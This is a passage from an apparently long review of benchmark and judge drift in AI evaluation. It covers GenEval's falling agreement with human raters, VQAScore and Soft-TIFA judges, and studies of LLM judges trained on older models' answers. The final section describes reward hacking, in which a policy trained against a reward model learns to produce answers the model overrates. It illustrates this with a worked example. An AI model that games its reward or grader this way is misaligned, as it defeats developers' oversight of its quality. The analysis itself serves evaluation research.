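Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 short prompts from templates. The prompts ask for one object, two objects, a number of objects, an object of a given color, two objects in a given position, or two objects of different colors. All the objects belong to the 80 categories in COCO, a collection of labeled everyday photographs. The grading has four steps:

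1. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO, outlines the objects it recognizes with a confidence of at least 0.3. For counting prompts the minimum is 0.9, because the detector otherwise finds too many copies of each object.
2. For color, the program crops the image to the object, paints the background gray and has CLIP choose the best match among ten colors.
3. For position, it compares the centers of the boxes around the two objects. The centers must be separated by more than a tenth of the boxes' combined width or height.
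4. The image passes only if every object, number, color and position in the prompt is right.

To validate this procedure, Ghosh and colleagues took 400 images each from two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and 400 real images from the web. Five annotators described each image. GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

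Ghosh and colleagues tuned two of GenEval's settings on the same human labels. In cross-validation, GenEval agreed with people on about 82% of the held-out images, but the researchers report no test that held out one of the three sources. GenEval already underrated the stronger IF-XL by more than it underrated Stable Diffusion 2.1. It scored IF-XL at 61% where people gave it 72%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 50% where people gave it 57%. The researchers also noted that detectors trained on photographs do poorly on art that looks very different.

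### The 2025 audit

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator made one image per prompt. Six of them also made a second set from rewritten prompts, in which a language model had added detail, because their developers had trained them to work that way. Three people judged whether each image matched the original prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided. These are the results without rewriting, with gaps calculated before rounding:

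| Generator | GenEval | People | People minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

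Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The benchmark's grader stays the same while new models' outputs change, and its scores move away from human judgment. The gap was about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators and largest for the newest.

The trend is more trustworthy than the size of any single gap, because the audit used the same questions for every generator. In 2023, people passed 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, 14 points more than in the audit, but they saw a different sample of images and answered different questions.

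GenEval also ranked models in the wrong order. It scored Gemini 6 points below Qwen-Image, while people scored Gemini slightly higher. The two were practically tied in the human scores, with a difference of only four images out of 553. The error is clearer for Gemini and Bagel, because GenEval scored Gemini 3.4 points lower than Bagel while people scored it 5.4 points higher. Papers on new generators often reported gains of two or three points, which are smaller than these errors.

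Drift also hid the fact that GenEval was saturated. With rewritten prompts, people passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the four strongest generators, which left these generators almost no room to improve on the benchmark. GenEval's own scores for them ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%, so the benchmark still seemed able to separate good generators from better ones. One of the four, Flux.1-dev, dates from August 2024, and Kamath and colleagues conclude that GenEval had been saturated for more than a year.

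### How much of the gap is new error?

An evaluator with fixed error rates understates gains in quality, so a growing gap does not have to mean that GenEval became worse at grading individual images. Suppose it passes 87% of correct images and 14% of incorrect ones, whichever generator made them. If a share h of a generator's images is correct, its GenEval score is

0.87h + 0.14(1 − h) = 0.14 + 0.73h.

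When h is the human score, this formula comes within 2 points of the actual GenEval score for six of the eight generators. It implies that GenEval agrees with people on 86% to 87% of images from every generator, slightly better than at release. Yet the gap grows from −2.5 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 11 for Gemini.

The formula fails for Flux.1-dev and Gemini, predicting GenEval scores that are 4.5 and 6.6 points too high, respectively. A developer who used it to correct Gemini's GenEval score would estimate that 84% of the images were right, still 9 points below the human figure. GenEval seems to have rejected correct images from these two generators unusually often.

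Kamath and colleagues attribute such rejections to the detector's training on COCO, where dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognized the table in Stable Diffusion 2.1's image but labeled the one in Bagel's image a bench. When a prompt asked for a toothbrush above a bus, the detector mistook the floating toothbrush for a bird.

The fixed rates are only a rough model. A weak generator's correct images mostly show single objects, which are easy to detect, while a strong generator's include harder combinations. The two rates could therefore have changed in ways that offset each other in the totals. Comparing GenEval's scores with human judgments image by image, within each prompt category, would show whether they did.

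A second audit has the same ambiguity. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a system that checks each image against the prompt, then edits or regenerates it if something is wrong. GenEval failed 227 of the system's images. The researchers had GPT-5.5 examine these failures, and it accepted 190 (84%), including all 16 on two-object prompts and 32 of 36 on position prompts.

Mun and colleagues consider this consistent with drift, but the 84% figure could arise without any. It is the share of GenEval's rejections that GPT-5.5 judged mistaken. The share of correct images that GenEval rejects is far lower. At four images per prompt, the 227 failures came from 2,212 images, so GenEval wrongly rejected about 9% of all the images if GPT-5.5 was always right. With the fixed rates above and a generator that is right 97% of the time, 83% of GenEval's rejections would be mistakes.

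Selecting among generated images can also change GenEval's error rates. No generator could score above 87% if GenEval always rejected 13% of correct images. But when Mun and colleagues generated 32 images per prompt and had another AI model pick the best, the average GenEval score rose from 85.0% to 96.4%. The chosen images were probably more accurate and easier for the detector to recognize. *RAISE* (2026) describes another system that refines images in several rounds. It appeared after the first audit but still presents a GenEval score of 0.94 as a main result.

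### Judges older and newer than the images

By the time of the audit, many researchers had replaced object detectors with vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simplest version, VQAScore. The score is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt.

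Kamath and colleagues tested whether this kind of grader also drifts. They computed VQAScore with three models from the same family, Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025), and measured AUROC against human labels separately for each of the eight generators. Each grader had a high AUROC on generators released before it and a progressively lower one on generators released after it.

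Few comparisons support this pattern. Qwen2-VL graded four generators newer than itself and Qwen2.5-VL graded three, but Qwen3-VL is newer than all eight generators. The judges also differ in more than age. Qwen3-VL may grade recent images well because it was trained on similar ones, or because it is a more capable model. Its results do show that the newest images were not simply too hard to grade.

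Either way, testing Qwen2-VL on every generator available at its release, even with each one held out in turn, would have overestimated its accuracy on the following year's generators.

### Splitting the prompt into small questions

Kamath and colleagues propose Soft-TIFA, a different way to use the same judges, and GenEval 2, a harder benchmark. Each of the benchmark's 800 prompts contains three to ten parts (objects, attributes, numbers or relations), and half of the objects are outside COCO's categories. In the best result from their human study, 35.8% of images had every part right, so the benchmark was far from saturated.

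Soft-TIFA works as follows:

1. The template that produced the prompt also produces one question for each part, with a known answer.
2. The judge looks at the image and answers each question separately.
3. The program records the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, rather than only whether it chose that answer.
4. The program averages these probabilities. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of parts that are right. The geometric mean, which multiplies n probabilities and takes the nth root, is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right, because one very low probability pulls it down sharply.

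One prompt asks for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven parts, and Qwen3-VL answers one question about each. For an image by Flux.1-dev, it gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 on five of the questions, but less than one in ten million on the two about the number of bicycles and cows. The arithmetic mean of the seven probabilities is 0.71, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

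Lin and colleagues had argued against splitting prompts into separate questions. Earlier methods had a language model write these questions. Given a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, one method produced "is the someone happy?" Writing the questions from templates avoids this problem, but only when the prompts also come from templates.

Smaller questions may help because the judge only has to recognize one thing at a time, even if the image as a whole looks unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues found that AUROC fell less on newer generators with Soft-TIFA than with VQAScore. The effect of rewriting the prompts points the same way, since it changes how images look without changing what they should contain. This table gives AUROC over all generators, with the geometric mean for Soft-TIFA:

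| Judge | VQAScore, original prompts | VQAScore, rewritten prompts | Soft-TIFA, original prompts | Soft-TIFA, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.898 | 0.852 | 0.929 | 0.926 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | 0.921 | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.888 |

With the Qwen judges, rewriting lowered AUROC by 0.030 to 0.054 for VQAScore and by at most 0.006 for Soft-TIFA. The sets of images are not perfectly matched, because the two oldest generators have no rewritten version. GPT-4o is an exception, as it did slightly better with one question than with many, so splitting the prompt does not help every judge.

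### Does Soft-TIFA drift?

A high AUROC does not show that the level of the scores matches human judgment. Kamath and colleagues also compared the levels, using Qwen3-VL as the judge and the original prompts:

| Generator | Parts right, people | Parts right, Soft-TIFA | Whole prompts right, people | Whole prompts right, Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
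| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3% | 50.1% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5% | 66.3% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 69.7% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0% | 67.1% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 70.9% | 16.0% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 80.8% | 26.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 82.8% | 31.0% | 44.6% |

Soft-TIFA's scores for parts support the claim that it is stable. If the judge gave correct parts an average probability of 0.96 and incorrect parts 0.13 for every generator, the resulting scores would be within 2 points of the actual scores for all eight. The actual part scores also show no unusual drop for Gemini, unlike GenEval's scores.

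The scores for whole prompts are less reassuring because they are too high for every generator. The excess is 2.7 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 13.6 for Gemini, and between 4.8 and 8.5 for the other six, without a steady trend. Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image is 10.8 points on Soft-TIFA but 4.2 points when people do the scoring.

Some of this comes from the formula, because the geometric mean can be much higher than the probability that every part is right. If the judge gives every part but one a probability of 1 and the last a probability of 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.22 for a prompt with three parts and 0.63 for one with ten, while a person would fail both images. As generators improve, more of their failures are near misses of this kind, so the score can become too high even if the judge answers every question correctly.

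The gap for Gemini is nearly twice that for Qwen-Image. Near misses do not obviously explain this difference, since people judged a similar share of parts to be right in both models' images. Some of it may be chance, because people labeled only half of the prompts, usually with one annotator per image.

Soft-TIFA also scores actions, such as one animal chasing another, much lower than people do. For the four strongest generators, its average score for actions was 31.4%, compared with 65.0% from people. This error matters more as images contain fewer other mistakes. In the experiments by Mun and colleagues, refining images raised the Soft-TIFA score for numbers from 57.6% to 85.0%, but the score for actions only from 37.6% to 41.6%, so much of the remaining room for improvement is in actions, where Soft-TIFA's scores matched people's least.

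### GenEval 2 since its release

Scores on the new benchmark have risen quickly. Mun and colleagues' system raised a small generator's whole-prompt score from 34.2% to 71.5%, and *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports 84.3% for a system that plans and edits images in several steps. For the generators of 2025, the geometric mean was already well above the share of images that people would accept, so these figures do not measure that share.

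Some developers now also train generators on GenEval 2's prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used half of the prompts for training and the other half for testing. The model that criticized images during training came from the same Qwen3-VL family as the benchmark's judge, so the researchers added a second judge from another family to check for shared bias.

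Their experiments also showed a limit of grading by parts. They told the critic to add sunset light to every scene it described. With two existing training methods, more than 82% of the test images then had unrequested sunset lighting. Soft-TIFA has no question about unrequested changes, so it can miss a change like this unless the change also damages a requested part.

Mun and colleagues did collect new human judgments, but on DrawBench, a different set of 200 prompts. When judging how well images matched the prompt, people preferred the refined images to the original generator's 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not confirm the large gain on GenEval 2, but it does not contradict it either, because DrawBench's prompts are more varied.

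The human labels that Kamath and colleagues collected cover generators only up to August 2025, and better generators have appeared since. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated from 1 to 10 how well images matched their prompts. Qwen-Image, which people in the GenEval audit had rated almost as highly as the best generator, averaged 3.04, compared with 8.96 for GPT Image 2. Measuring how well Soft-TIFA grades images from generators as strong as GPT Image 2 would require new human labels.

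Newer benchmarks start with good validation results, as GenEval did. *GenOlympiad* (2026), which targets the strongest generators, reports that its judge agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that needed specific visual evidence, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time when it had to base its answer on that evidence and 68.4% of the time when the researchers asked it directly.

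*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of benchmark aging. It continually generates new prompts so that developers cannot tune an image model to a fixed list. Its graders stay the same, however, and can still drift as the images change.

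## Judges fine-tuned on older models' answers and tested on newer ones

The three image judges in the GenEval audit differed in ability as well as age, so we can't tell from their results how much a judge depends on the age of its training data. Singh and colleagues tested this directly with text judges. They made two judges by fine-tuning the same language model with the same method, one on answers from older, weaker generators and the other on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge then graded both kinds of answer.

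### How the experiment worked

The researchers sorted nine open models into two groups by how often they answered correctly. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-style math problems, the four weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the five strong ones 42% to 50%. The models split into the same groups on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from fields such as law and psychology, where the weak models scored 34% to 43% and the strong ones 56% to 69%.

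Each judge learned from three weak generators or three strong ones. For judges built on models from the French company Mistral, the strong generators were newer versions of the weak ones:

| Family | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma-2-9B (June 2024) | Gemma-3-12B (March 2025) |
| Qwen | Qwen2-7B (June 2024) | Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) |

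For the judge built on Llama-3.1-8B, two Mistral models replaced the two Llama models, because models have trouble judging their own answers and may favor them.

The right and wrong answers in each pair came from the same generator, so a judge could not succeed by learning that one model is usually better than another. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, and the weak and strong sets used the same questions. The scores are consistent accuracies, which count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders of presentation. Unless stated otherwise, the test questions were not in the judge's training data.

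To create training material, GPT-4o graded each training pair several times, with an explanation each time. The researchers kept only pairs on which it reached both right and wrong verdicts. They then trained judges in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to reproduce explanations that led to the right verdict.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer a right explanation to a wrong one. It minimizes −log σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻)), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the right and wrong explanations since training began, and β controls how closely the judge stays to its starting point.
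- The combined method adds the two objectives with equal weight.

The experiments applied all three methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B on DeepScaleR, and to the two Mistral models on MMLU-Pro. For each of the 15 combinations, one judge was trained on weaker models' answers and another on stronger models' answers.

### Four ways to compare the judges

The results for Mistral-Small-24B with DPO on DeepScaleR illustrate the study's four measures:

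| Judge | Weak generators' answers | Strong generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Trained on weak answers | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| Trained on strong answers | 66.30% | 69.73% |

FutureProof is the weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong models' answers minus its accuracy on weak models' answers, here 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 points. A negative value means the judge is less accurate on newer models' answers than on answers from the models it was trained on.

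RefreshAdvantage measures how much up-to-date training helps a judge grade strong answers. It is the accuracy of the judge trained on strong answers minus that of the judge trained on weak answers, or 69.73 − 65.36 = 4.37 points.

BackCompatibility measures how a judge's score on older models' answers changes when a developer replaces the old judge with a new one. On these weaker answers, the new judge scores 66.30 and the old judge scores 68.56, so BackCompatibility is −2.26 points.

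CompatibilityShift is the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak answers minus its accuracy on strong ones, 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43 points. It measures how accuracy changes when a judge moves from newer answers to older ones, the reverse of FutureProof.

### Every weak-trained judge did worse on strong answers

These are the four measures for all 15 combinations, in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Singh and colleagues report:

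| Dataset, model and method | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR, Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| DeepScaleR, Llama-3.1-8B, combined | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| DeepScaleR, Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| DeepScaleR, Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
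| DeepScaleR, Ministral-8B, combined | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| DeepScaleR, Mistral-Small-24B, SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| DeepScaleR, Mistral-Small-24B, DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| DeepScaleR, Mistral-Small-24B, combined | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Ministral-8B, SFT | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.0 | 2.3 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Ministral-8B, combined | −1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
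| MMLU-Pro, Mistral-Small-24B, SFT | −1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Mistral-Small-24B, DPO | −0.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Mistral-Small-24B, combined | −1.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 | −2.0 |

FutureProof is negative in every row, but the drops are modest, averaging 3.6 points on DeepScaleR and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 2.7 points between two equally hard sets. Seven of the nine drops on DeepScaleR are larger than that, but none of the six on MMLU-Pro are. All six MMLU-Pro results are drops, but the judges graded the same answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be.

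Accuracy on older models' answers was still a good guide for choosing a judge. The nine weak-trained DeepScaleR judges rank in nearly the same order by accuracy on weak answers as by accuracy on strong ones. The top two swap places, but they are only 0.15 points apart on strong answers. A developer who could test only on older generators would have overestimated every judge's accuracy on newer ones, but would still have chosen one of the best two.

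The training method and the underlying model also mattered more than the age of the training data. On strong answers to DeepScaleR problems, the outdated Llama judge trained with the combined method scored 55.3%, while the up-to-date one trained with DPO alone scored 40.9%. With DPO, the outdated Mistral-Small-24B judge (65.4%) beat the up-to-date Ministral-8B judge (59.2%).

Training judges on strong models' answers always made them more accurate on such answers, by an average of 4.1 points on DeepScaleR and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro. The paper's text attributes the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-Small-24B with DPO, but according to the accuracies in its results table, that judge gained 4.4 points and Ministral-8B with the combined method gained 7.6. The text also cites the 7.6 figure as evidence that larger judges benefit more from new data when their training includes DPO. The corrected figures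 for DeepScaleR don't support this, since the gains with DPO were 4.3 points for Ministral-8B, 4.4 for Mistral-Small-24B and 7.0 for the small Llama model. On MMLU-Pro, the larger judge gained more with every method.

On older answers, retrained judges lost only 1.1 points on average on DeepScaleR and gained 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. With DPO training, the two smaller judges improved on older DeepScaleR answers, but Mistral-Small-24B lost 2.3 points. That loss is an exception to the claim in Singh and colleagues' abstract that judges trained with DPO consistently improve on older answers.

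A new judge also makes scores harder to compare over time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores can change when the judge does, even if the answers stay the same. A developer who replaces a judge therefore has to rescore some old answers with the new judge before comparing this year's generators with last year's.

### Stale training or harder answers?

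A weak-trained judge might do worse on strong answers because its training is out of date, or because those answers are harder for any judge. The accuracies of the same models before judge training help to separate these explanations. This table gives average accuracy on strong answers minus average accuracy on weak ones, in points:

| Judges | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | −3.5 | −1.4 |
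| Trained on weak answers | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Trained on strong answers | +1.6 | +1.0 |

Before being trained as judges, the models already did worse on strong answers than on weak ones, by about as much as they did after training on weak answers. Ministral-8B dropped by 4.7 points before training on DeepScaleR, more than any of its three versions trained on weak answers.

On average, training on weak answers from old generators therefore helped the judges grade strong answers from new ones almost as much as it helped them grade weak ones. On DeepScaleR, it raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points on weak answers and 19.3 points on strong ones. Comparisons of these gaps need some caution because the smaller models started close to the 25% that random guessing would score, so their accuracy had little room to drop.

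But the strong answers were not inherently harder to grade. After training on them with DPO, Mistral-Small-24B scored 69.7% on strong answers and 66.3% on weak ones, reversing its original gap. The same reversal happened in 14 of the 15 combinations. The strong answers evidently contained enough information for the judges to learn to tell right from wrong.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose a judge loses m points whenever it grades the group it did not train on, and strong answers cost it a further h points whatever its training. FutureProof is then −(m + h) and CompatibilityShift is h − m, so

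m = −(FutureProof + CompatibilityShift) / 2

h = (CompatibilityShift − FutureProof) / 2.

For Mistral-Small-24B with DPO, m is 3.3 points and h is −0.1, so the mismatch between training and test answers accounts for the whole drop. Averaged over all nine combinations on DeepScaleR, m is 2.6 and h is 1.0. On MMLU-Pro, m is 1.0 and h is zero.

This is compatible with the results from before judge training, which suggest that harder answers explain the whole drop. The models would have done worse on strong answers even without judge training, so outdated training did not create the gap. But up-to-date training would have removed most of it, so the drop is still a drawback of using an outdated judge.

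The experiment can't show what the judges learned from the strong answers. They may have learned to detect subtler mistakes, which should also help them grade the next generation of models. But the strong-trained judges were tested on the same three generators they had trained on, so they may instead have learned those generators' habits, which would help much less with a new model.

Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the shelf-life study, found a far larger effect, the 51-point fall described earlier in how often Qwen2.5-72B rejected wrong solutions. Outdated fine-tuning cannot explain that fall, because the model was not fine-tuned as a judge.

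The effects may differ so much because the two studies gave judges different tasks. Zhou and colleagues showed the judge one solution at a time and asked whether it was correct. Judges accepted more of the strong generators' wrong solutions, but also slightly more of their right ones, so part of the change may be that judges were more likely to accept anything that reads well. A judge choosing between a right and a wrong solution from the same generator can't make that mistake, because both read equally well. The gap between the strongest and weakest generators was also larger in Zhou and colleagues' study.

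One reason the underlying model matters so much is that judges in their study often solved the problem themselves and compared their own answer with the one they were grading. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution. Training on new answers would not necessarily fix that, but a judge that can solve more of the problems would make fewer such mistakes.

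### Updating a judge instead of replacing it

A developer with an old judge could train it a little further on new answers instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO. They took judges that had gone through the weak answers three times and trained them once through the strong answers, with β raised from 0.1 to 1 so that the judges would change less. These are the accuracies on strong answers:

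| Model | Trained on weak answers | Updated with strong answers | Trained only on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The update gave the Llama judge about half of the benefit of starting again. It did almost nothing for the other two.

Singh and colleagues conclude instead that the advantage of a judge trained from scratch over an updated one largely disappears for the two Mistral models. In their own results, however, the judges trained from scratch are still 4.3 and 3.7 points more accurate than the updated ones. The near-zero values they cite match the updated judge's accuracy minus the old judge's, which means that updating barely changed the judges' accuracy.

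They also report that updating improved FutureProof for all three judges, which is correct but misleading. For Mistral-Small-24B, the gap between weak and strong answers shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8, but 1.7 points of that came from doing worse on weak answers and only 0.7 from doing better on strong ones. Because FutureProof measures only a difference, a judge can improve on it by getting worse at grading old generators' answers. Developers should also look at accuracy on new answers.

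With β left at 0.1, the update worked better for the Llama judge (38.4%), but Ministral-8B fell to 53.1% and Mistral-Small-24B to 62.4%, both below the outdated judges they started from.

The updated judges improved on questions they had already trained on. For Ministral-8B, accuracy on strong answers rose by 3.0 points on those questions but did not rise on new ones. The weak and strong training sets cover the same questions, so the update mostly repeated questions these judges had already seen. The comparison with judges trained from scratch is also somewhat unfair, because those judges went through the strong answers three times. A longer update, or one with new questions, might work better.

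### New questions cost more than new generators

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to questions from the training set, to measure the effect of familiar questions. The same models generated the answers in both tests, so only the questions differed.

Averaged over all the judges, accuracy was lower on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, by 4.9 points on DeepScaleR and 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro. Both losses are larger than the average losses from moving to stronger generators (3.6 and 0.9 points). Before judge training, the same models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by an average of only 0.3 and 0.8 points, so the unfamiliar questions were not much harder. The judges had probably learned the answers to some of the training questions, which makes it easy to pick the right solution without checking the reasoning.

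Accuracy falls further when both the questions and the generators change. The Mistral-Small-24B judge, trained with DPO on weaker models' answers, scored 76.6% on familiar questions with weak answers, 68.6% on new questions with weak answers, and 65.4% on new questions with strong answers. Testing it on the training questions with weak answers would have overestimated its accuracy on new questions with strong answers by 11 points, only 3 of which come from the change of generator.

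If every generator answers the same questions, testing a judge on a held-out generator still leaves that generator's questions in the training data. The test will therefore overestimate how well the judge will perform when developers write new, harder questions to challenge new models. Holding out both the generator and the questions avoids this.

### Limits of the design

The most important missing comparison is with an unfamiliar generator as strong as the ones the judge was trained on. When a judge trained on weak generators graded strong answers, the generators were both stronger and new to it. Training a judge on two weak generators and testing it on the third would show how much accuracy it loses on any unfamiliar model. Only a further loss on strong generators would be evidence that strength or release date matters. The test would also show whether a held-out score on old generators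 predicts accuracy on newer ones, which is what a developer needs to know.

Research on reward models suggests that judges could lose substantial accuracy just because answers are unfamiliar. In a survey, Liu and colleagues describe a study that used the probabilities of DPO-trained language models as reward scores. The accuracy of these scores fell by up to 7% on answers from a different model. Liu and colleagues also note that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models write longer answers, so an answer's style can be unfamiliar to a judge even when its quality is no higher.

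In another respect, the test was easier than judging real future models would be. Each strong generator came from the same family as a weak one, and less than a year separated the oldest weak generator from the newest strong one. Answers from a new company's model, or from one trained in a new way, may be harder to judge than answers from a successor to a model in the judge's training data. For the Llama judge, the weak and strong groups also overlap in time. Ministral-8B, in the weak group, came out a month after Qwen2.5-7B, in the strong group, so the comparison for that judge reflects differences in strength more than age.

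All the generators were small or medium-sized open models, and the strongest solved only half of the DeepScaleR problems. The study covers one increase in strength, between models far weaker than current ones, so it gives no basis for assuming a drop of three or four points with each new generation.

To build pairs, the researchers kept a question for a generator only if the generator's 20 attempts included at least one right and one wrong answer. This left 36% of the DeepScaleR problems for Gemma-2-9B and 47% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the problems dropped for Gemma were hard ones it never solved, while many of those dropped for Llama were easy ones it always solved. The test therefore leaves out mistakes that a generator makes every time, which could be the most convincing ones because no correct attempt exists to expose them.

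Every question had an answer that a program could check. This makes the labels more reliable than human ratings, although an answer with faulty reasoning counts as right if its final result is correct. It also means the results may not apply to judges of essays, advice or conversation, where developers need an AI judge more because a program can't check the answers.

### Evaluators that worked on other generators

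No one appears to have independently replicated the shelf-life study. Huang, Bu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuned judges could beat GPT-4 on tests that resembled their training data, but generalized less well than GPT-4.

Evaluators that run as ordinary programs may carry over better to other models, because a program that checks a requirement directly is less likely to depend on the style of the model it grades. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) presents a method that learns small sets of checking programs from GPT-4.1's outputs. These programs often worked on a different model's outputs too, raising F1 by up to 54.4 points, though the results varied more than on GPT-4.1's outputs.

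In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a trained evaluator helping a stronger, unfamiliar generator. They trained a critic to write feedback on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder, and rewarded it when the revised programs passed their tests. On a set of competitive programming problems, the critic raised the share that Qwen2.5-Coder solved by up to 106% in relative terms. It also raised the share solved by GPT-4o, a stronger model that had supplied none of the training programs, by up to 23.5%. The smaller gain does not necessarily mean that the feedback was worse, because a stronger generator leaves fewer mistakes to fix. Both gains also depend on how well the generator uses the feedback, so they don't directly measure the critic's grading accuracy.

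A judge can also be smaller than the model it grades. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) showed a model the correct solution so that it could find the flaw in a wrong attempt, then trained a verifier to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. An 8-billion-parameter generator solved 26.4% of a set of hard mathematics problems after repeated revisions with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, and 27.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The verifiers had trained on that generator's own attempts, so the result supports training a judge on the current model's answers but doesn't show that a judge trained on an older model's answers stays valid.

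They also kept one verifier fixed while the generator trained further with its feedback. On the hardest problems, the accuracy of the generator's first attempts rose from 10.7% to 14.7%, and revising them with the same verifier's feedback raised accuracy to 27.3%. The verifier was therefore still useful after the generator had improved. However, the generator had been trained to use that verifier's feedback, and its reward was based on the known answers, so fooling the verifier would not have increased its reward.

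## Reward models while a policy trains against them

Wu and Raghunathan's fixed verifier stayed useful as its generator improved, but the generator was not rewarded for exploiting the verifier's errors. A reward model lacks this protection because the policy is trained to raise the score that the reward model gives.

### How training changes the outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model and train a reward model on people's choices between them, using the loss given earlier. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

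When the last step begins, the reward model grades the same kind of answers it learned from. Each update then makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

An invented example shows how far this can go. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing answer y, r(y) is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, the policy with the best balance gives y a probability proportional to

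π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

Suppose that λ is 1 and that every answer deserves a score of 0. The reward model gets all of them right except for one odd kind, which makes up one answer in a thousand and receives a score of 8. Training multiplies the weight of that kind by e⁸, or about 2,981, so its share of the policy's answers becomes

0.001 × 2,981 / (0.999 + 0.001 × 2,981) = 75%.

A test on the starting policy's answers would barely detect the fault, because only 0.2% of random pairs contain an answer of this kind. A test on other generators would also miss it, unless one of them happened to write many such answers. The trained policy, however, writes them three times out of four. The reward model's errors helped produce that policy, so no set of independently built generators can substitute for it in a test.

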